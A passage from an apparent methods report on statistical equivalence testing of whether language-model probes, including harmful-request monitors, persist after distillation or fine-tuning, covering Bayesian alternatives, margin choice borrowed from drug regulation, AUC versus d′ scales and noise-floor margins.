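Resampling the prompts in the independent set gave 95% intervals of −0.024 to +0.005 for Math-7B, +0.027 to +0.056 for Llama, 0.000 to +0.022 for 14B and −0.026 to −0.003 for 32B. When these are approximately converted to 90% intervals, Llama passes non-inferiority at a margin of 0.02 and the 32B model narrowly fails. This is the reverse of the first result, so a conclusion at this margin would have to name the prompt set.

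The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. The frozen probe's performance changed by +0.027 ± 0.012, which gives a 90% interval of about +0.017 to +0.037. The probe clearly lost no performance, but the result doesn't establish equivalence at a margin of 0.02.

These results do not extend to distillation in general. Each family had only one distilled model, so the intervals reflect variation between prompt groups, not between independent training runs. Distillation did change the geometry, rotating the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees.

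### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible losses before the experiment, and update it with the data to get a posterior. They also need a margin. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, stress that evidence that an effect is exactly zero supports a different claim from evidence that it is negligible. A common type of Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with a nonzero effect, so it does not establish that a loss is smaller than δ. Two other Bayesian methods do address that claim.

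The first uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which is the range from −δ to δ. The researcher computes the 95% highest density interval (HDI), the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. The researcher accepts equivalence if the HDI lies entirely inside the ROPE and rejects it if the HDI lies entirely outside. If the HDI is partly inside and partly outside, the researcher leaves the question open. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (Kruschke, 2018) sets out this decision rule.

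The other method is the interval Bayes factor, which measures how far the data shift the odds that the loss is within the margins:

Bayes factor = (posterior odds that −δ < L < δ) / (prior odds that −δ < L < δ)

By convention, researchers often require a value of at least 3 or 10. Both methods have one-sided versions. *Boundary selection of equivalence regions in (Bayesian) equivalence tests* notes that the equivalence region can be open at one end, so a Bayesian non-inferiority test would use all losses below δ as its region.

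The two methods can disagree, as the inconclusive last row of the earlier table shows. The observed loss there is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.015. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability that the loss is within ±0.02 is 31% before seeing the data and 75% after. The HDI runs from −0.019 to 0.037, so the ROPE method is inconclusive. But the odds of equivalence rise from 0.45 to 3.05, a Bayes factor of 6.8, and someone using a threshold of 3 would declare equivalence despite a 23% posterior probability that the loss exceeds the margin. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the Bayes factor to 14.5, although the posterior probability of equivalence falls slightly.

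*Decisions about equivalence* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with TOST in simulated experiments with 50 to 500 cases per group and margins of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. In the smaller experiments, TOST and the ROPE method never declared equivalence, and they generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful. The interval Bayes factor had more power but also more false positives. The paper recommends it, especially for small samples.

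Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the extra power came from a looser standard. They repeated the simulations with the Bayesian thresholds adjusted so that each method declared equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference equaled the margin. The Bayes factor and the ROPE method then had almost identical power. This required Bayes factor thresholds from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior, and an HDI containing between 34% and 94% of the posterior instead of 95%. They also note that Linde and colleagues' own results, with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, included false positive rates above 60% for the smallest margin.

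TOST remained less powerful than the calibrated Bayesian methods in small samples, because it cannot declare equivalence when the 90% interval is wider than the distance between the margins, even if the observed difference is zero. For very small samples, Campbell and Gustafson recommend a different frequentist test. It declares equivalence when the absolute observed difference is below the 5th percentile of the values expected if the true difference equalled the margin. This test matched the calibrated Bayesian methods almost exactly.

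That test always has some chance of declaring equivalence, but the chance may be nearly the same whether the true loss is zero or equal to the margin. If the margin is 0.02 and the standard error is known to be 0.03, the test declares equivalence when the observed difference is within about 0.0023 of zero. This happens 5% of the time when the true loss is 0.02 and only about 6% of the time when it is zero. The 90% interval would extend about 0.05 in each direction, and few readers would accept that as evidence of persistence.

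In their reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues argued that calibration matters little to how researchers use these methods, since their comparison had deliberately used typical thresholds. They are right that researchers who use an uncalibrated Bayes factor will declare equivalence more often in practice. But Campbell and Gustafson's result explains why, and it undermines the idea that a Bayes factor can make up for having too few runs.

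In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz repeated the comparison with "undecided" as a separate outcome. They found that the interval Bayes factor was undecided more often when the conditions truly differed than when they were equivalent. The method is therefore biased towards equivalence overall, and changing its thresholds symmetrically did not fix this. They reached the same conclusion in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024), where they suggested that comparing an HDI or a confidence interval with the ROPE might be preferable.

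A probing study may need smaller samples than those in this debate. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations is very demanding, whereas a margin in AUC may be at least as large as the standard deviation between runs. In the five-pair example above, the margin was nearly four times the standard deviation of the paired differences.

The use of a Bayes factor can be justified without relying on a 5% error rate. Campbell and Gustafson explain that it minimises the average loss from mistakes if true effects are distributed like the prior and the threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. If q is the prior probability of equivalence and a false claim of equivalence is k times as bad as a missed one, the threshold should be k(1 − q)/q. With the 31% prior above and a false claim nine times as bad, the threshold is about 20, and the Bayes factor of 6.8 is well below that.

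Readers of a persistence claim will want to know how often the method would declare persistence when the true loss is δ. TOST and the non-inferiority test limit that rate to about 5% by design. Researchers who prefer a Bayesian method can estimate the rate before the experiment by simulating many studies with a true loss of exactly δ and finding the fraction that meet their threshold.

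## Deciding how much loss would matter

All of these methods need a margin, δ, and the choice of margin can decide the result, as it did for Tsatsos's distilled models. The margin is a judgement about how much loss would matter, so no calculation can settle which one is right. A researcher can base that judgement on a practical decision, on a theory of what training does to the representation, or on the share of the original advantage that should survive.

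### A loss that would change a decision

The best argument for a particular margin is that somebody would act differently if the loss were larger. Suppose a company uses a probe to flag harmful requests and sets its threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless ones, the most the company can tolerate. The company then mainly cares how many harmful requests the probe misses.

To get from AUC to missed requests, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two normal distributions with the same spread (standard deviation). Write d′ for the distance between their means, measured in spreads. This is the class separation. Tsatsos derives its relation to AUC by taking one random score from each class and subtracting. The difference has a mean of d′ and a spread of √2, and AUC is the probability that it is above zero, so

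AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.326 spreads above the harmless mean, so

share of harmful requests caught = Φ(d′ − 2.326)

The table applies both formulas to a probe that starts with an AUC of 0.95.

| AUC | Loss | Harmful requests caught | Extra misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.01 | 45% | 5 |
| 0.93 | 0.02 | 41% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 30% | 20 |

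If the company would retrain the probe once it missed 5 more harmful requests in every 100, the margin is about 0.01. A margin of 0.05 would allow 20 more misses, though it may sound strict.

The company could also skip the conversion, record the share of missed requests in each run and set the margin at 5 percentage points. This is safer because a monitor's errors depend on its threshold, which AUC does not take into account. When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes' AUC on the independent prompts changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. At the same threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful before the move and 38% to 68% after it. A company that kept the old threshold would have seen many more false alarms, although the probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before. Anyone setting a margin for a monitor should therefore specify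 whether the operator resets the threshold after the change.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a fixed margin suits only a decision that depends solely on whether the loss is above or below that margin. A company's choice between keeping a probe and retraining it is close to that kind of decision. A fixed margin usually doesn't suit the readers of a research paper, because they will use the result for different purposes. Koobs and Koning would prefer researchers to report an upper confidence limit on the loss, which each reader can compare with the loss that matters to them.

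That is a good reason to publish the limit next to the verdict. But anyone who claims that a representation persisted still needs a margin, because the claim implies that some losses would have been too large.

### A loss that a theory rules out

A theory can be used to set the margin if it implies that losses above a certain size should not occur. Suppose someone proposes that distillation harms a frozen probe only by rotating the direction that separates the classes, and by no more than 30°. The probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the classes form two equally round normal clouds and the separating direction turns by an angle θ, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, as Tsatsos shows. At 30° it keeps 87%, so the theory rules out a loss of more than about 13%. A probe that would otherwise have an AUC of 0.90 should therefore fall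 no lower than 0.867, which gives a margin of 0.033.

Such a margin is useful because the result helps test whether rotation explains the loss. A loss clearly above 0.033 would show that something other than rotation had reduced the probe's performance, or that the clouds were not round.

The margin is only as reliable as the assumptions used to set it. In the distilled models, the measured rotations implied that the frozen probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a probe trained on the same model, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding and suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe does not use. If so, a margin based on the full angle was too wide.

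Lakens notes that most theories in psychology do not specify which effects would be too small to support them. Claims that fine-tuning "largely preserves" a representation are no more precise. When a theory does predict a range of effects, a researcher can test that prediction by trying to reject the values on both sides of the range. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls such a prediction an interval hypothesis.

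### How drug regulators set a margin

A researcher who has no decision or theory to set the margin can still ask how much of the original advantage should survive. Drug regulators have detailed guidance on a similar question. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a company compares its new drug with the established one. This comparison can show that the new drug works only if the margin, the largest loss of benefit the company will accept, is no larger than the established drug's own benefit over placebo.

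The International Conference on Harmonisation endorsed ICH E10, a guidance on control groups, in 2000 for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. ICH E10 caps the margin at the smallest effect that the established drug would reliably have in the planned trial, and adds that it should be "suitably conservative". In practice the margin is usually smaller than this cap. For example, in a trial that measures deaths, regulators would want the new drug to retain a substantial fraction of the established drug's benefit. ICH E10 does not explain how to calculate the margin.

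The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) divides the calculation into two steps. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug, usually taken as the lower end of a 95% confidence interval from earlier placebo-controlled trials. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect, and it cannot exceed M1.

The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that a company compared with streptokinase in heart attack patients. Combined, the earlier trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, which became M1. Clinicians decided that a new drug should keep at least half the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a mortality increase of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

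Trials of heart drugs now usually require the new drug to keep at least half the effect, partly because a stricter requirement would often make the trials too large to run. The FDA applies M1 more strictly than M2. If a trial cannot rule out a loss of M1, there is no assurance that the new drug works at all. A trial that narrowly misses M2, for instance by ruling out only losses above 52% instead of 50%, may still be acceptable.

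The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) takes the same approach to showing that a drug works. In its example, the interval for the established drug's effect runs from 10 to 16, so a margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the effect. The agency still listed this guideline as a draft in August 2026, after the consultation ended on 31 May, so it may replace its 2005 guideline with a text that differs from this draft.

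Regulators and drug companies have disagreed about the preserved fraction. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective and often poorly understood. It preferred to require that the new drug have some effect, as in a placebo-controlled trial. The FDA kept the fraction because it considered it wrong for patients with a serious illness to lose most of the benefit of an existing treatment. The European Medicines Agency accepts a fraction as a safeguard when the aim is to show that a drug works, but not as a clinical justification in itself. If the established drug has a very large effect, losing a fixed percentage of it could seriously harm patients.

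### The same steps for a probe

Each part of the regulators' calculation has a counterpart in a probing study.

| Drug trial | Probing study |
|---|---|
| Placebo | Text-only classifier that sets the baseline |
| Established drug | Control arm |
| New drug | Treated arm |
| Established drug's benefit over placebo | Control arm's advantage |
| M1 | Lower confidence limit on the advantage, from pilot runs |
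| M2 | Margin δ |

In the invented example, the research group trains six pilot runs of the control arm and measures the AUC at each horizon. The group treats the baselines as fixed, which ignores uncertainty about them. Both arms use the same prompts and therefore share a text-only baseline, so a loss of AUC is an equal loss of advantage.

The group takes the one-sided 95% lower limit of each advantage and decides that training on the new task may cost at most 20% of it. With s for the standard deviation between runs,

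margin = 0.20 × (advantage − 2.015 × s/√6)

where 2.015 is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. At horizon 8, the advantage is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 and its standard error is 0.020/√6 = 0.0082. The lower limit is therefore 0.0335, and 20% of that is 0.0067.

| Horizon | Mean AUC | Baseline | Advantage | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
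| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.2918 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.012 | 0.2501 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.1677 | 0.0335 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0335 | 0.0067 |

Using a margin of 0.05 at every horizon would change the meaning of the claim from one horizon to the next, though it would be simpler. A loss of 0.05 is 17% of the observed advantage at horizon 1, 28% at horizon 4 and 100% at horizon 8. If the treated arm's true AUC at horizon 8 were 0.551, the probe would barely outperform the text-only classifier, but the group could still correctly report that the loss of 0.049 was within the margin.

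The margin of 0.0067 is only a third of the standard deviation between runs, so the test at horizon 8 will need many runs. The group might therefore be inclined to choose a margin based on how many runs it can do. Lakens similarly suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their resources allow them to study. With 100 participants per group, 80% power and a true difference of zero, that margin would be 0.414 standard deviations.

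The European Medicines Agency rejects "an arbitrary achievable margin" and advises companies to say so when no feasible trial can meet the expected standard. This is the better position for claims of persistence. A margin set by the budget shows how large a loss the experiment could rule out, which is worth reporting, but a smaller budget does not make a larger loss acceptable. If the group lacks the budget for the test at horizon 8, it can drop that horizon from its claim.

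### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

A placebo gives a drug trial a natural zero, but the baseline for a probe depends on how good a text-only classifier the researcher builds. Tsatsos tried several on XSTest, where the Math-7B probe had an AUC of 0.878. The best classifier used short character sequences and reached 0.728, one using single words reached 0.679, and one using only prompt length reached 0.508. Allowing the probe to lose 20% of its advantage over the baseline would give margins of 0.030, 0.040 and 0.074 respectively. A weak baseline could therefore more than double the margin, so a researcher should use the strongest one available and report how they looked for it.

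Drug regulators often have several earlier trials from which to estimate M1, whereas a pilot is a single experiment. Six runs with the same code and data cannot show how much the advantage would vary between laboratories or versions of the dataset. When only one earlier trial exists, the FDA suggests a wider interval, such as 99%, as a cautious approach. In the invented pilot, using the lower end of a two-sided 99% interval would reduce the margin from 0.0067 to 0.0034 at horizon 8, but only from 0.058 to 0.057 at horizon 1.

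A drug trial without a placebo group has to assume that the established drug works as well as it did in the past, which regulators call the constancy assumption. A probing study doesn't need this assumption, because it can measure the baseline and the control arm again in the main experiment with little extra work. This resembles the three-arm trial, with a placebo group, that the European Medicines Agency considers scientifically ideal. If the control arm's advantage at horizon 4 turned out to be 0.10 instead of 0.18, the group would see that its margin of 0.0335 allowed a loss of a third of that advantage.

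The group could even avoid this problem by testing the preserved share directly:

(treated AUC − baseline) > 0.80 × (control AUC − baseline)

In a related regulatory method, the synthesis approach, a company specifies only the fraction and combines the uncertainty from the old and new trials. According to the FDA, the drawback is that nobody can judge in advance whether the permitted loss is acceptable in absolute terms. A fixed margin is also easier to explain and plan for, so the invented example uses one.

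The fraction has a weaker justification in probing than in medicine, because a probe that loses 20% of its advantage doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. The group could have chosen 10% or 30%. But most readers would take "persists" to mean that most of the advantage remains, and a 20% limit on the loss comfortably meets that expectation.

Preserving a given share of the probe's advantage would not be enough if someone relied on the probe. Suppose the probe at horizon 1 served as an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the normal model used earlier, it would catch about 30% of events at an AUC of 0.90 but only 18% at 0.842, the lowest value within the margin. At the lower AUC, the alarm would therefore miss about 12 more events in every 100. A user who could accept only 5 more would need a smaller margin.

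### Equal losses of AUC are unequal losses of separation

A fixed share of the AUC advantage also has different meanings at different points on the AUC scale. Inverting the earlier formula gives the class separation for any AUC:

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the table, each probe loses 0.05 of AUC.

| AUC before and after | d′ before and after | Loss of d′ |
|---|---|---|
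| 0.99 to 0.94 | 3.29 to 2.20 | 1.09 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 1.81 to 1.47 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 0.95 to 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.18 | 0.18 |

The same loss of AUC corresponds to a loss of separation six times as large at the top of the table as at the bottom. AUC cannot exceed 1, so once the two distributions hardly overlap, moving them further apart changes few of the pairwise comparisons it counts. The classes can therefore move a long way back together before AUC falls noticeably.

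In the Llama case, a probe trained on the distilled model reached an AUC of 0.931 on XSTest, and the frozen probe from the base model reached 0.897. The gap is only 0.034, but by Tsatsos's calculation the frozen probe lost 12% of the available separation.

The choice of scale affects the margins in this invented example mainly at horizon 1. Ignoring sampling error, 20% of the AUC advantage there is 0.060. If the group instead subtracted the baseline's d′ from the probe's d′ and allowed a 20% loss of that difference, AUC could fall by 0.041. At horizon 8 both methods give a margin of 0.010, because AUC is almost linear in d′ near chance.

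The FDA faced a similar choice of scale when it set margins for new clot-dissolving drugs. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, mortality falls by 20 percentage points when 80% of untreated patients die, but by only 5 points when 20% die. Mortality after heart attacks had been declining, so a margin in percentage points based on old trials might have exceeded the established drug's current benefit. The FDA therefore set margins on the ratio of death rates, which had been more stable over time.

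A margin on the d′ scale makes sense when the claim is about how far apart the classes are, as with the rotation theory, which directly predicts a loss of separation. The d′ scale is also preferable when AUCs are above about 0.9, or when a study compares losses between horizons or layers with very different starting AUCs. AUC is the natural scale if the claim is about how well the probe ranks cases. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, counting misses and false alarms is better.

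Using d′ has drawbacks. Its interpretation depends on the scores being roughly normal, which the researcher should check by plotting them. If the two classes have different spreads, d′ measures the distance between the means relative to an average of the two spreads, and no longer predicts the misses at a given threshold. d′ is also infinite for a run with an AUC of 1, and very noisy when the AUC is close to 1. A standard deviation of 0.01 in AUC between runs corresponds to about 0.08 in d′ when AUC is 0.90, and to about 0.5 when it is 0.99. The researcher also has to convert each run's AUC to d′ before averaging, because converting the mean AUC gives a different result.

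The group in the example keeps its margins on the AUC scale because its claim is about mean AUC and no horizon starts with an AUC above 0.90. If the claim were about separation, the group would need a margin of about 0.04 at horizon 1.

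## What pilot variability can and cannot contribute to the margin

The pilot in the invented example measured the control arm's advantage and the standard deviation between runs at each horizon. The group based its margins on the advantage and used the deviation only to allow for sampling error. A researcher could also base the margin on the deviation, but that margin would support a different claim from persistence. The case for doing so is that if two models trained with the same recipe can differ by 0.02, a loss of 0.02 hardly matters. This is appealing because it seems to replace a judgement with a measurement.

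### Four sources of spread

A pilot can measure at least four kinds of spread, and none of them belongs in every claim.

| Source of spread | How a pilot measures it | Claims it belongs in |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Repeat the training with new seeds | Any claim about a training recipe |
| Probe fitting | Refit the probe on one model's activations | Claims about a probe that someone will fit only once |
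| Prompts | Resample the test prompts | Claims about prompts beyond the test set |
| Layer choice | Compare the scores at several good layers | Claims that do not fix the layer in advance |

Training seeds can vary at several stages. Knopov and Shvai analysed 125 BERT models, made by fine-tuning each of 25 pretrained copies with five seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance in accuracy on two tasks and 13% on a third. A pilot based on fine-tuning a single pretrained copy does not include this variance, so its standard deviation is too small for any claim that goes beyond that copy.

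Refitting a probe can change its score very little or substantially. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used a rank correlation to measure how well a linear probe predicts a language model's error on each token, beyond what the model's confidence reveals. Refitting the probe from 20 random starts on GPT-2 gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.001. On Qwen 2.5 14B, seven refits fell into two clusters, four near 0.185 and three near 0.251. A frozen probe has no such spread. When the probe is refitted, a researcher can reduce the spread by averaging several refits, so it is a poor reason to tolerate a larger loss.

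When both arms use the same test set, including sampling error from the prompts can greatly overstate the spread between runs. Knopov and Shvai show this with SST-2, a sentiment task with 872 test items. All 25 of their runs classified the same 82% of the items correctly, so the runs' accuracies were much closer together than if each run had used a fresh set of items. The variance from drawing new items was 3.6 times the variance between runs. Adding the two variances would more than double the standard deviation and any margin proportional to it.

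The researcher chooses the layer, so it does not vary at random. In Carmichael's models, the scores of the three best layers differed by less than 0.015. This difference matters if the researcher picks a new layer for every run, because each score then partly reflects a lucky pick. In the invented example, the group chose one layer in advance, so layer choice adds nothing to the spread between runs.

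### Setting the margin at the noise floor

A noise-floor margin starts from replicates, which are models that nobody would call different because they share a recipe and differ only in their seeds. The researcher computes the standard deviation s of their scores and sets

δ = k × s

where k is a number such as 1 or 2. At horizon 1 of the invented example, s is 0.010, so k = 2 gives a margin of 0.020.

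There is no standard value for k. The difference between two replicates has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and about 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Setting k near 2.8 therefore tolerates any difference that two replicates might plausibly show, while k = 1 suits someone who considers s itself the ordinary amount of variation.

### A five-point margin for unlearning

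Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) calibrated a margin to seed noise in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. Unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a finished model. The study used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. To make the model forget one class at a time, the researchers trained it further with random wrong labels for that class and correct labels for the others.

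The popular method SalUn restricts this training to the weights that most affect the model's error on the class to be forgotten, in this case half of all weights. The idea is that these weights hold the information. To test whether the selection matters, Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn with training a random half of the weights and with training all of them, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the comparison for ten classes from each collection, with three seeds.

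All three methods stopped the models from giving the forgotten label. Habbati and colleagues then measured what remained in the activations. They refitted a linear probe and recorded the share of the forgotten class that it identified. They also ran a few-shot test, which averages the activations of five images from the forgotten class and checks whether other images of that class are closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. For reference, they retrained models from scratch without the class.

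The equivalence margin was set in advance at ±5 percentage points, for two stated reasons. The first was that the few-shot score had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points between seeds on CIFAR-10, so a difference within the margin was considered indistinguishable from noise. The second was that any difference that mattered to an attacker would be larger than 5 points, but no evidence was given for this.

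On CIFAR-10, the few-shot test identified 93.2% of the forgotten class after SalUn, 93.9% after training a random half of the weights and 93.6% after training them all. Every pair of methods passed the equivalence test with p below 0.001. The retrained models scored 41.5%, so most of the information had survived all three methods. Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training signal, about 92% of which was already in the later layers before any weights were selected. All three methods therefore changed mostly the same part of the network.

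The few-shot test was inconclusive on CIFAR-100. The three methods scored 25.5%, 26.7% and 27.4%, and no pair was shown to be either equivalent or significantly different. Scores varied by about 13 points from class to class, and Habbati and colleagues estimated that they would need about 40 classes instead of ten. Even with 40 classes, equivalence would have meant little, because the fully retrained models also scored 25.5%. By this measure, the unlearned models had kept almost nothing that retraining would have removed, so the methods could hardly differ in how much they preserved.

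For CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues relied instead on the linear probe, which varied less. All pairs differed by at most 0.6 points and passed with p below 0.001. The table compares the 5-point margin with the gap between SalUn and full retraining.

| Measure | After SalUn | After full retraining | Gap | Margin as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 41.5 | 51.7 | 10% |
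| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 6.2 | 81% |
| Few-shot, CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.0 | No gap |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | 87.4 | 5.1 | 98% |

The margin is strict for the few-shot test on CIFAR-10, so the equivalence result there is convincing even if one rejects the argument from noise. For the linear probe on CIFAR-100, two methods could pass even if one had removed nearly everything that full retraining removes. The observed differences were much smaller than that. With ten classes, a difference of 0.6 points and a p-value below 0.001 imply that the 90% interval stays within about 2.5 points of zero. This rules out a difference of more than about half the gap, which is useful but weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests.

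Another problem is that the noise figure of 3 to 4 points is typical of a single class, while the test compares means over ten classes. On CIFAR-10, those means varied between seeds by only 0.3 to 0.8 points for the three methods, so the experiment could detect differences well below 5 points.

If the margin had come from the noise on CIFAR-100 instead, it might have been about 13 points. The 90% intervals for the three unresolved few-shot comparisons, calculated from the published p-values, all lie within about ±9 points. All three would then have passed, because the noise that left them unresolved would also have widened the margin enough to contain their intervals.

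In another experiment, Habbati and colleagues trained only the earlier layers. The linear probe then scored 92.2% on CIFAR-100, equivalent to its 92.5% after SalUn, but the few-shot score was 59.0%, 33.5 points higher than after SalUn. Passing an equivalence test is therefore evidence only about the measure used in the test.

### A margin borrowed from layer choice

Carmichael's margin came from a different kind of spread. The study's main finding was that some language models lack the error signal that the linear probe detects. In the Pythia family, whose models share a training recipe, most scored between 0.21 and 0.38, but three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10. Those three might still have the signal in a form that a linear probe misses, so Carmichael compared the linear probe with a small neural network on ten models from the wider study and found the two equivalent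 within ±0.03.

The margin of ±0.03 was twice 0.015, the tolerance for choosing among the best layers. That tolerance shows how little the choice of layer matters, but the margin needed to reflect how much better a nonlinear probe would have to be to change the conclusion. Carmichael's other results suggest that this is roughly 0.10, the gap between the lowest healthy score among the Pythia models (0.208) and the highest of their three low scores (0.106). By that standard, ±0.03 is stricter than necessary, so the unsuitable justification did no harm.

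The equivalence result applies only when both probes use the same training settings. When Carmichael tuned the nonlinear probe separately, it beat the linear one by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons, and by as much as 0.067. But none of the low-scoring models tested with the tuned probe reached 0.21, and that supports the conclusion better than the equivalence test does.

### Why the noise cancels

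The main objection to noise-floor margins follows from Knopov and Shvai's formula for the number of runs. For an equivalence test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, when the true difference is zero, each arm needs about

n = 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² = 17.1 × s² / δ²

The 1.645 comes from the 0.05 level. The 1.282 comes from the power: both one-sided tests have to succeed, so each may fail only 10% of the time. Substituting δ = k × s gives

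n = 17.1 / k²

The standard deviation has disappeared. A researcher needs about 17 runs per arm with k = 1, 8 with k = 1.5 and 4 or 5 with k = 2, however noisy the measurements are. (The real numbers are slightly higher, because the test has to estimate s.)

With a fixed margin, doubling the noise quadruples the number of runs needed, which gives researchers a reason to measure carefully. A noise-floor margin removes that reason because it doubles along with the noise, so the number of runs needed stays the same. A group could fit its probes on too little data or test them on too few prompts and still pass just as easily, while being more likely to miss real damage. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of persistence favors poor experiments in much the same way.

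In Knopov and Shvai's BERT models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.002 on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task, 0.005 on SST-2, and 0.061 on RTE, a small task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Margins of two standard deviations (k = 2) would be about 0.004, 0.010 and 0.122, and all three tasks would need the same number of runs. But mean accuracy on RTE was 0.628, and guessing between the two answers gives about 0.5, so a margin of 0.122 would allow a model to lose almost all of its advantage over guessing.

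In the same data, mean accuracy on RTE differed by 0.098 between two learning rates, with a 90% interval of 0.074 to 0.123. Few people would call a ten-point difference negligible, but it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.122 only because the upper end of the interval exceeds the margin by about 0.001.

In the invented example, the problem appears within a single study. The table compares a margin of 2s with the group's own margins, which preserve 80% of the advantage.

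| Horizon | Advantage | s | 2s | 2s as a share of the advantage | Group's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 7% | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 9% | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 17% | 0.0335 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 80% | 0.0067 |

The noise-floor margin doubles between horizon 1 and horizon 8, while the probe's advantage over the baseline shrinks to a sixth of its original size. The margin therefore allows the largest drop in AUC where the probe has the smallest advantage. At horizon 8, the probe's AUC could fall from 0.60 to just above 0.56, against a baseline of 0.55, and the result would still count as persistence.

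The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) does not accept a margin justified by dividing the treatment difference by its standard deviation. That ratio shows how hard a difference is to detect, but it does not help show whether the difference matters to patients. Knopov and Shvai take the same view of machine-learning experiments and describe their margin of 0.01 as "a judgement about practical consequences, not about detectability".

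### What a noise-floor margin can support

A defender could reply that the cancellation is intended. Someone who trains only one model accepts whatever score its seed produces. If training on a new task shifts the average score by less than scores already vary between seeds, that person has little reason to care about the shift. On this view, the margin should grow with the spread between seeds because users already accept larger differences when the spread is larger.

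This argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that the average effect of the new training is no larger than ordinary retraining variation. That might help a developer who wants to know whether the choice between two recipes matters more than the seed. But it does not imply that the representation persisted. At horizon 8, the claim could be true even if the model had lost most of its advantage, because the control runs varied so much.

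Even for this claim, k = 2 is generous. Suppose the runs in both arms are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the true mean loss is exactly k × s. The probability that a random treated run scores below a random control run is then

Φ(k/√2)

which is 64% for k = 0.5, 76% for k = 1 and 92% for k = 2. A loss that shows up in 92 of every 100 comparisons between single runs is hardly hidden by the noise. A value of 0.5 fits the words "no larger than ordinary variation" much better, but it requires about 69 runs per arm.

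The deviation should also include only variation from the source that the claim is about. For a claim about retraining, the researcher should average several probe fits for each run so that probe-fitting noise does not widen the margin.

### Precedents in drug testing

Regulators sometimes let variability widen a margin. To sell a generic drug, a company usually has to show that the generic delivers about as much of the drug to the blood as the original does. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. For some drugs, blood levels vary so much from one dose to the next, even in the same person, that this test would need a very large number of volunteers. Regulators in Europe and the United States therefore allow reference-scaled limits, which widen in proportion to the original drug's variability.

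The limits widen only when the variation within a person exceeds about 30%, and the company has to measure that variation by giving the same volunteers the original drug more than once. European rules allow widening for the peak concentration and cap the limits at about 70% and 143%, which they reach when the variation is 50%. American rules have no such cap. Both systems still require the observed ratio to stay between 80% and 125%, so a drug with a large average difference fails even if its variation is high.

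European rules also require the company to explain why a wider difference in peak concentration would be clinically unimportant. The usual argument is that patients already take the original drug safely even though their blood levels vary from dose to dose. So the case for scaling depends on evidence about patients as well as the size of the noise. For a probe, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that users manage well with models whose AUCs differ by 0.02. A pilot cannot provide that, because it shows only that the AUCs differ.

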